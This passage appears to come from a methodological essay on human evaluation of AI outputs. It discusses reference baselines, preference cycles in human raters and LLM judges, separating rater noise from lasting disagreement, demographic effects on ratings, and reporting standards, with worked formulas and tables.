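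Researchers have used single models as fixed references, mostly with AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline model, and the order changed with the baseline. A ranking from comparisons between all the models agreed better with Arena's human votes (Kendall's tau of 0.863) than a ranking against the usual single baseline (0.821). Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. A graded series of references would at least avoid baselines that win or lose almost every comparison.

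An evaluator could measure quality in hours of expert work, which would give results that anyone can understand, such as "as good as what an accountant produces in three hours". The evaluator could ask experts to submit drafts after one, two, four and eight hours. But experts differ in skill, and a half-finished report has different faults from a finished but mediocre one. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. Their scores would have roughly matched at some time limit between the two, though automatic tests rather than raters scored the work.

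When money is the reference, a rater chooses between summary A and summary B plus a payment, and the evaluator looks for the payment that makes the two equally attractive. The payment can be any amount, but a euro is worth more to a poor rater than to a rich one, and cash doesn't resemble a summary. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in 2025 that Americans who used generative AI would want about $98 on average to give it up for a month. That is the value of access to a tool, and a reader can infer little from it about the quality of any one answer.

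Planted errors are probably the best choice for a narrow task such as summarising news, where an editor can list the facts that matter. For essays or advice it is hard to say what the errors would be, and the other four references vary in too many ways or resemble the outputs too little.

### Where speech, images and video are better placed

An engineer can add noise to a recording or compress a picture in tiny steps with a single control. Fan and colleagues list ten collections of images, video and 3D objects made to find the smallest damage people notice, most with 51 or 100 levels of compression for each item. People can distinguish far fewer levels. In a 2016 study, most pictures had only four to seven distinguishable levels among JPEG's 100 quality settings. Looking at two versions of a picture also takes much less time than reading two essays.

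Even a damaged copy can have more than one attribute, though. In Fan and colleagues' own experiment, participants wore a headset and looked at 3D objects made of coloured points. The researchers damaged either the colours or the shapes, using the same range of compression settings for both. For most objects, people noticed damage to the colours at a lower setting, so a setting of 30 isn't generally equally noticeable in the two series. The researchers didn't test how people would weigh damage to both at once.

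Speech has a similar complication. In the Vienna experiments, listeners understood at least 87% of isolated words at every setting of the multiplicative noise reference, but only about 20% at the worst setting of the additive one. Listeners could therefore like two sounds equally but understand one better than the other. A match based on preference might mislead an engineer designing an emergency radio.

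These advantages also depend on having an original. A picture made from a written prompt can be beautiful but leave out half of what the user asked for, and a synthetic voice can be clear but sound bored. Adding blur or noise to a reference wouldn't reproduce such faults, so raters would have to weigh different attributes against each other, as they do with text.

### Whether matching and choosing agree

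If a reference and an output match, a rater who has to choose between them should pick each about half the time. This often fails when people set the match themselves and the options have several attributes. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, 1988) described two road-safety programmes. One would limit casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme with fewer casualties. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% gave an answer that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

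Tversky and colleagues explained this by prominence. When people choose, they tend to take the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, perhaps because that choice is easy to justify. Matching requires them to think in amounts, so they trade the attributes off against each other.

Later experiments have found the same kind of gap. In a 2020 study by Arvid Erlandsson and colleagues, participants stated how many male patients a project would have to save to be as attractive as one that saved 100 female patients. About nine in ten answered 100. When the same people then had to choose between the two projects, more than 80% chose the one for women. Either they had a preference that the matching task didn't show, or having to choose made them use a tie-breaker they didn't care much about.

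For AI outputs, this is another reason not to let raters set the reference themselves. Ines might give style a lot of weight if researchers asked her how many facts could be missing before the editor's summary was only as good as a badly written AI summary. If they asked her to choose between the two summaries, she might just take the more accurate one. The method of constant stimuli avoids most of this difference because researchers compute the match from choices. In 1990 Raphael Bostic, Richard Herrnstein and R. Duncan Luce found that people's valuations of gambles contradicted their choices less often when the researchers derived the valuations from a series of choices.

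The Vienna group also compared matches with direct judgements. Six trained listeners matched four test signals with two noise references and then ranked the signals from best to worst. For three listeners, both references gave the same order as the ranking. The other three listeners' matches contradicted their rankings, two with the additive reference and one with the multiplicative one. Averaged over all six listeners, the matches gave the same order with both references. Each listener's matches were uncertain by about 2 decibels, so some of the contradictions may have been due to chance. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI-written text.

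### Cycles in one rater's choices

A majority can prefer output A to B, B to C and C to A even if each voter's preferences are consistent. If one person's preferences formed such a cycle, matching the three outputs to a reference could not produce an order that fits them, because settings on a scale can't form a cycle.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, attributes cycles in preferences to different qualities dominating different comparisons. Suppose summary A lacks one fact and is dull, B lacks two and reads well, and C lacks three and reads even better. A rater who judges by style when the summaries differ by one missing fact, and by accuracy when they differ by two, prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

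A rater might also change priorities from one comparison to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows how a language model's choices can form cycles when they mix several individually consistent orders of preference. Ines's choices could also form cycles if she read as an editor in the morning and as a commuter in the evening.

Most of the recent measurements concern AI judges. Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare every pair of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) first discarded every comparison in which swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on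 long answers. They counted only sets in which two of the choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge choosing at random would have a higher rate of circular preferences than if they had counted every set.

| Study | AI judge | Sets of three with a cycle | Rate for coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
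| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | Several judges | 0–1.7% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | 50% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the weakest judge, was not much more consistent than random choice. The better judges produced few cycles, and GPT-4-Turbo's were most frequent when the three models being compared were similar in quality, which is what we would expect if the cycles came from close calls. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles between models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking.

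Gupta and Kumar are more worried, because between a third and two thirds of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. But eight summaries form 56 sets of three, so even a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two articles. The uneven spread is more interesting, since for one judge half the articles had no cycles while one article had them in 17 of its 56 sets. This unevenness could still be noise, because a single reversed choice between a very good summary and a very bad one can create several cycles. Repairing the cycles didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

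There is much less evidence from people. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), people compared all 15 pairs of six answers to a question, never judging two pairs from the same question in a row. The results were far from consistent, but the study treats them as a measure of human consensus, which differs from how often one person's choices form a cycle. There seems to be no published rate of such cycles for individual people judging AI outputs.

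Any such rate would need a comparison with noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. Take a rater who truly prefers A to B to C and picks the favourite 80% of the time in every pair. The chance of a cycle is p × (1 − p), or 16%. If the choice between A and C is easier than the other two, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the chance is about 7.5%. A study that found cycles in a tenth of people's choices would therefore show nothing more than ordinary inconsistency. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with gambles. Tversky reported cycles in some people's choices in 1969, but in 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues showed that preferences that vary from moment to moment, without ever being circular, could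 explain most of the evidence.

An evaluator who wants to measure cycles can use a coefficient from the 1940s that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend for AI judges. One rater compares every pair of n outputs, and s_i is the number of comparisons that output i wins. The number of cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

and the coefficient is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of cycles. If six outputs win 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, then T = 20 − 19 = 1. The most that six outputs can have is 8, so the coefficient is 0.875. Coin tossing would give 0.375 on average. The same rater should judge all the pairs twice, so that the evaluator can see which cycles return.

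Even if no cycles appeared, a reference might not work for everyone. The three raters matched one summary at 7.5, 6 and 0, yet they would never produce a cycle, because each applies a fixed weight.

### Matching the same outputs through two references

A more direct test is to match the same outputs to two references that vary in different attributes. If the outputs share one quality, they should rank in the same order on both references.

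The Vienna engineers came close to this with their noise references. Averages collected from five trained groups over about seven months gave 20 pairs of matches, and 17 of them fell within 2 decibels of the curve that relates one reference to the other. The engineers also tried a third reference, which reversed the polarity of the speech signal at random. Its matches with the other two predicted fairly well how those two would match each other. But all three references were clean speech degraded by some kind of noise, and using references that resemble each other makes the test too easy. Untrained listeners' matches for the vocoder did not fall on the curve.

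For news summaries, a suitable design would have five steps:

1. The evaluator picks ten AI summaries of one article with different strengths, including some that are accurate but dull and some that are lively but careless.
2. An editor writes two graded series. One loses facts while the writing stays good, and the other keeps every fact while the writing gets clumsier.
3. Each rater compares every summary with several versions from both series, in random order. The evaluator computes the matches from these choices.
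4. On another day, the rater repeats the comparisons with the series that loses facts.
5. For each rater, the evaluator counts how many of the 45 pairs of summaries both series put in the same order, and how many the repeated matches put in the same order.

The repeat shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. Suppose a rater's repeated matches order 39 of the 45 pairs the same way. If the two series agree on 38 pairs, one quality describes this rater's judgements well enough, but if they agree on only 28, the order depends on the reference.

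The evaluator should check each rater before averaging, because the order of the averages can reverse from one reference to another even when every rater is consistent. In a hypothetical example, summary P scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and summary Q scores 6 for accuracy and 7 for style. The raters have the same three weights as before. One reference varies in accuracy with its style fixed at 6, and the other varies in style with its accuracy fixed at 7.

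| Weight on accuracy | P, matched on accuracy | Q, matched on accuracy | P, matched on style | Q, matched on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 4.25 | 6.75 |
| Average | 4.5 | 7.75 | 5.75 | 5.25 |

The first rater prefers P with either reference, and the other two prefer Q with either reference. But Q has the better average match when the reference varies in accuracy, and P has the better average match when it varies in style. A reference that varies in accuracy gives extra weight in the average to raters who care about style, because they need a large change in accuracy to make up for a small change in style. Q has the better median match with both references.

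If each rater ranks the outputs in the same order whichever reference is used, but the order of the averages reverses, each rater has a single standard of quality that differs from other raters' standards. The evaluator could still report a separate match for each rater. If a rater's own order changes between references by more than it changes when the same comparison is repeated, no single match describes even that rater's opinion, and the evaluator should measure accuracy and style separately.

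The test would take each rater about six hours at one comparison a minute, since twelve comparisons for each match, ten summaries and three rounds make 360 comparisons. An evaluator could run it once on a small panel before deciding whether to build a reference for the task.

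## Whether differences between raters are noise or lasting disagreement

An evaluator who asks raters to repeat some of their judgements two weeks later can also see whether Ines and Tom still disagree about summary A. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes two models of disagreement between raters. In the objective model, ratings are noisy readings of one underlying value, so averaging them can recover it. In the subjective model, every rating is a valid judgement without noise, even when raters disagree. Raters have different tastes and also get tired, so real ratings almost certainly contain both lasting disagreement and noise, and the amount of each matters.

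### The four parts of a rating

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) among its sources. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to tests of how well people work with AI. For ratings of AI outputs, the model is

rating = overall average + item + rater + (rater × item) + error

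- The item part is how much better or worse than average an output seems to raters in general.
- The rater part is how generous a rater is with every output.
- The rater-by-item part is how much more or less a rater likes one output than the item and rater parts predict. Tom's low opinion of summaries that leave out the cost belongs here.
- The error part is whatever changes when the same rater judges the same output again.

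In the earlier model, the rater-by-item part comes mostly from differences in q_i, and the error is ε. A rater who stretches the scale also adds to the rater-by-item part, though normalisation can remove this effect.

Suppose Tom gives summary A a 2 when his usual strictness and the summary's average score predict a 3. The one-point difference could come from his view about the cost or from a lapse of attention. Adding raters doesn't show which, because each rater has their own opinion of the summary and makes their own error, and the evaluator sees only the sum of the two. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes the same limit in its data, which have one observation for each combination of conditions.

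If Tom rates summary A again and his view hasn't changed, any difference between his two scores is error. Each score has its own error, so

error variance = ½ × average of (first rating − second rating)²

Suppose each rater scores each output twice, and the squared difference between the two scores averages 1.4. The error variance is half of that, 0.7. If the rater-by-item and error variances sum to 1.5, the remaining 0.8 is lasting disagreement.

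With ten raters, these two parts contribute (0.8 + 0.7) / 10 = 0.15 to the variance of an output's average, so its standard error is about 0.4 points. With a thousand raters, the standard error falls to about 0.04. But a typical person's stable view still differs from the average by √0.8, or about 0.9 points, because adding raters doesn't change individual views.

Compare this panel with one whose members share the same views and differ only by noise. In both panels, the item variance is 1.0.

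| | Lasting disagreement and noise | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Rater-by-item variance | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error variance | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Contribution to the variance of a ten-rater average | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between a rater's first and second ratings | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Typical distance of a person's stable view from the average | 0.9 | 0 |

An evaluator with only one rating per person and output could not tell these panels apart, although their averages mean different things. Suppose one summary's average is one point higher than another's. In the noise-only panel, everyone really prefers the higher-rated summary. In the other panel, if tastes follow a normal distribution, about one person in five has a stable preference for the lower-rated one.

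A very reliable average doesn't settle the matter either. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports how beautiful people found a large set of photographs. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.976, but two individuals correlated at only about 0.40. Both figures can be true at once. If two raters correlate at ρ, the averages of two panels of k raters correlate at

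kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.40, panels of 60 people are enough to reach 0.976.

### What happens when people judge twice

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They took the texts from four tasks, choosing ones on which earlier raters had disagreed. If raters differed only by noise, they would disagree with each other as often as with their own earlier answers. Dividing the rate at which raters disagreed with themselves by the rate at which they disagreed with each other therefore gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between raters is noise.

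| Question about the text | Agreed with other raters | Agreed with themselves | Share of disagreement due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |

Most disagreement about these texts was noise, even on whether they were offensive. Lasting disagreement was greatest on whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider an objective question. All the raters contributed to the noise, since even the most consistent one repeated only 81.5% of their answers. However, this calculation counts real changes of mind as noise, and the sample is small.

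Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that low agreement between raters and high consistency within each rater would identify the subjective texts. Two experts classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications didn't fit this pattern, and the experts often disagreed. So it may be hard to tell from reading a text which kind of disagreement it will cause.

Impressions of people seem to be much more personal. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) asked 993 people to rate voices or faces from 1 to 9. Each person judged one characteristic and rated every voice or face twice, so the researchers could separate personal taste from error. In the first experiment, with 84 German voices, ratings of how masculine, old or healthy a voice sounded depended more on shared judgement than on personal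 taste. Ratings of how friendly or trustworthy it sounded depended about equally on both. In the second experiment, with clips of minor celebrities, personal taste outweighed shared judgement for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness.

The time between repeats may explain part of the contrast with Abercrombie and colleagues' results. Lavan and Sutherland's whole task took between five and ten minutes, so some listeners may have remembered their first answers or stayed in the same mood. In two earlier experiments that Abercrombie and colleagues review, consistency fell as the gap grew, so a preference that lasts five minutes may not last two weeks. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes avoiding the biases of repeated questions by checking a rater's choices for cycles, but a lack of cycles doesn't show that a preference will last.

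There is little evidence from repeated ratings of AI-written text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning. When raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The error variance on those pairs was therefore at most 0.5, which suggests that some of the disagreement about meaning is lasting.

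*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences, because people had repeated those more often (34 times out of 46) than slight ones. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't show how often two people would disagree about the same answers.

Noise and lasting disagreement often occur together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presented some moral scenarios more than once and found that people's answers were less stable on the harder ones. People also agreed with each other much less on the scenarios where their own answers were unstable. The most contested outputs may therefore be the ones that people found hardest to judge, rather than the ones that reveal the deepest differences in values.

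Raters can disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each rater answered the same way every time, the calculation would put their difference in the rater-by-item part, although they might agree completely if the question were clearer. Before treating lasting disagreement as a difference in taste, evaluators should ask some raters what they thought the question meant.

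### How much groups explain

If lasting disagreement followed age, gender or nationality, an evaluator could report an average for each group and describe most people fairly well. Several datasets record raters' backgrounds for this purpose. Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES in 2023. In one part of it, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. PRISM, released in 2024, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, but only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so nobody can check directly whether two people would have chosen differently.

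*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) closed part of this gap with a dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another dataset from several countries, criticises PRISM for lacking diverse values and tilting heavily towards the West.

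Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, with some answers expressing traditional values and others secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone is a poor guide to which answer someone will prefer.

The way developers usually choose outputs for comparison can hide disagreement between raters. When the researchers drew four answers from a language model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security. A religious rater and a secular one can't show that they disagree if all four answers are secular. Rater-by-item variance therefore depends on the outputs as well as the raters, and may be low only because the outputs were too alike. To get more varied answers for Community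 Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several at once that represented different values.

Demographic groups usually explain much less of the variation in ratings than differences between individuals do. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets in which people had judged hateful, toxic or offensive comments. In one, 262 people had judged about 50 comments each, and an earlier analysis had found effects of their backgrounds. When Maurer and colleagues added a term for each rater's general strictness, no background characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Without this term, 50 answers from one strict older rater can look like strong evidence about older people.

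Groups still mattered for particular comments. Older raters, for instance, reacted more strongly to hateful words, and women may have objected more to slurs about prostitution. But when Maurer and colleagues split another dataset's raters into two random halves with similar backgrounds, only about half the effects appeared in both.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained only a limited part of the variance between raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender or age on whether people called a tweet sexist, but Black raters' odds of doing so were 5.5 times those of white raters. Differences between tweets still accounted for most of the variance.

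*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) disagrees, reporting that combinations of traits contribute substantially even where single traits don't. This is plausible, but a detailed combination can also single out one person. Five age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups, five levels of education and five political positions make 1,250 combinations, more than many datasets have raters. A model given all five traits may just be learning the habits of individual raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies in which traits helped didn't compare them with telling the model which rater was answering.

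A difference between groups can matter even when it explains only a small share of the variance. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles. With two equal-sized camps, this would mean that a random member of the higher-scoring camp scores above a random member of the other about 68% of the time. The camps would differ, but knowing someone's camp would be a poor way to predict their attitude. When language models answered as simulated people, political views appeared to explain 60–69% of the variation. A panel of simulated raters could therefore make groups look far more uniform, and further apart, than they are.

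### Where raters converge

Raters have lasting differences even in judging loudness. The three observers' matches on Fletcher and Munson's data sheet had a standard deviation of 5.6 decibels, or a variance of 31. Three people and one tone are a very small sample, but with differences of this size, raters can still seem to agree if the sounds vary widely. Sounds spread evenly from 20 to 100 phons have an item variance of about 533, so the personal differences would make up only about 6% of the total variance. If all the sounds lay between 55 and 65 phons, the same differences would make up nearly 80%.

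Raters of the customer-service calls likewise agreed less when the calls were more alike. In Lavan and Sutherland's second experiment, the speakers covered a narrower range of ages, and shared judgement contributed less to ratings of age. As AI outputs become more alike in quality, raters will seem to disagree more even if their tastes stay the same.

People differ more when they judge how they feel about a sound. In *Activation in human auditory cortex in relation to the loudness and unpleasantness*, Behler and Uppenkamp (2020) tested 19 listeners with very low tones in repeated runs and found large variation in loudness and unpleasantness. They also describe an earlier study in which people who suffer from low-frequency noise could hear the tones about as well as a comparison group, but found them unacceptably unpleasant even when barely audible.

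*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found a similar divide between what people can observe and what they infer. Shared judgement contributed more than personal taste to ratings of masculinity, but less to ratings of trustworthiness. Yes-or-no answers also produced more shared variance, so the form of the question can make people's judgements look more alike. Maria Pombo, a psychologist at New York University, cites studies of beauty judgements in which personal taste contributed three times as much variance as shared taste.

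Evidence on AI outputs and related material suggests the following order, from most to least agreement, with the unsettled cases last.

| Quality | Evidence | Likely source of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | The evaluator can count the words that listeners understand | Hearing, attention and knowledge of the language |
| Audible damage | Different panels give similar averages when the damage ranges widely | Mostly noise, with some lasting differences in tolerance |
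| Similarity of form between texts | Agreement of 0.606, with stable repeats | Some of both |
| Similarity of meaning between texts | Agreement of 0.329, with stable repeats | Partly lasting differences, perhaps in how raters read the question |
| Friendliness or trustworthiness of a voice | Personal taste at least equals shared judgement | Largely lasting disagreement |
| Harm and offence | Frequent disagreement, and inconsistent answers on contested texts | Both, depending on the text |
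| Humour | No repeated ratings of AI-written jokes seem to exist | Unknown |

The evidence on audible damage comes mostly from averages, which can agree even when individuals don't. The Vienna engineers measured individuals and found that matches differed between people by much more than each person's own uncertainty.

*StereoTales* (2026) had people and language models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 pairs of a group and a trait. The language models agreed with each other more than the people did, and *StereoTales* describes the people as "individually noisier raters". But disagreement between people doesn't show that each person's ratings are noisy, since each might give the same rating if asked again.

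Two 2026 papers also report very low agreement without showing whether the raters had stable opinions. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, people rated AI-written reasons for recommending a product or a film, and their agreement was close to zero (−0.006 to 0.079). In an unfinished audit for *VoiceNet*, two raters chose the same level of a voice attribute only 27.5% of the time.

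At the other extreme, nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scored 300 AI responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Agreement this high means that neither noise nor differences in taste changed the relative scores much, and it suggests that the responses ranged from plainly good to plainly bad.

### What a report of human ratings should include

An average with a margin of error leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to interpret it. Six things would fill the gap:

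1. The population the raters represent, how the evaluator recruited them, and whom the evaluator excluded.
2. The instructions, word for word.
3. The references or anchors, and the range of outputs in the test.
4. The spread between raters for each output.
5. How consistently raters repeated their judgements, and after how long.
6. The uncertainty of the average, allowing for a different panel and different outputs.

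For the bridge article, an evaluator might report (the figures here are invented) that 120 of the newspaper's readers compared summary A with the editor's series, and that the median match was three missing facts, with a margin of error of half a fact. The middle half of readers had matches between two and five. When thirty of them repeated the task two weeks later, their matches typically moved by one fact. Such a report would show that most of the spread was lasting disagreement.

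Having raters score outputs a second time needn't take much work. If 30 raters each score the same 20 outputs twice, the evaluator gets 600 differences between first and second scores, enough to estimate the error variance to within roughly 12%. Yet Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported raters' consistency with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. Over a quarter of the 56 didn't make clear how long the evaluators had waited between the two ratings.

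Evaluators also tend to understate the uncertainty of an average. In Varadhan and colleagues' standard Hindi test, 113 listeners each rated 100 clips by the synthesiser VITS. The scores had a standard deviation of 20.6 points, but the published margin of error for the average is only 0.38. We get that figure by treating all 11,300 ratings as independent:

1.96 × 20.58 / √11,300 = 0.38

But 100 ratings from one generous listener are not independent. If listeners' personal averages for VITS had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for a new panel of 113 listeners would be 1.96 × 10 / √113, or about 1.8 points. New sentences would add uncertainty. A listener's general generosity would cancel out when comparing two synthesisers, because the same listeners rated both, but a preference for one synthetic voice would not.

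Reporting standards already cover much of this. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, published by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz in 2022, is a long questionnaire about the outputs, the raters, the instructions and the qualities judged. It also asks about agreement between raters and each rater's consistency with their own judgements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey showed that many researchers don't report such details. Without them, studies are hard to repeat. In 2023 Belz and colleagues looked for human evaluations in language technology that other laboratories could reproduce. Only 13% of the papers they considered had enough obtainable information and low enough practical barriers. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made reproducing them questionable.

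Some evaluations repeat well. For *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), researchers ran an online test of speech quality twice on separate days and got similar results, even though fewer than 10% of the raters took part both times and the second run collected a tenth as many ratings.

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends running such repetitions with new raters and at different times, then comparing both the averages and the individual answers. It warns that high agreement within each run doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. For example, a first panel of editors and a second panel of commuters could each be nearly unanimous about the bridge summaries but rank them differently from each other.
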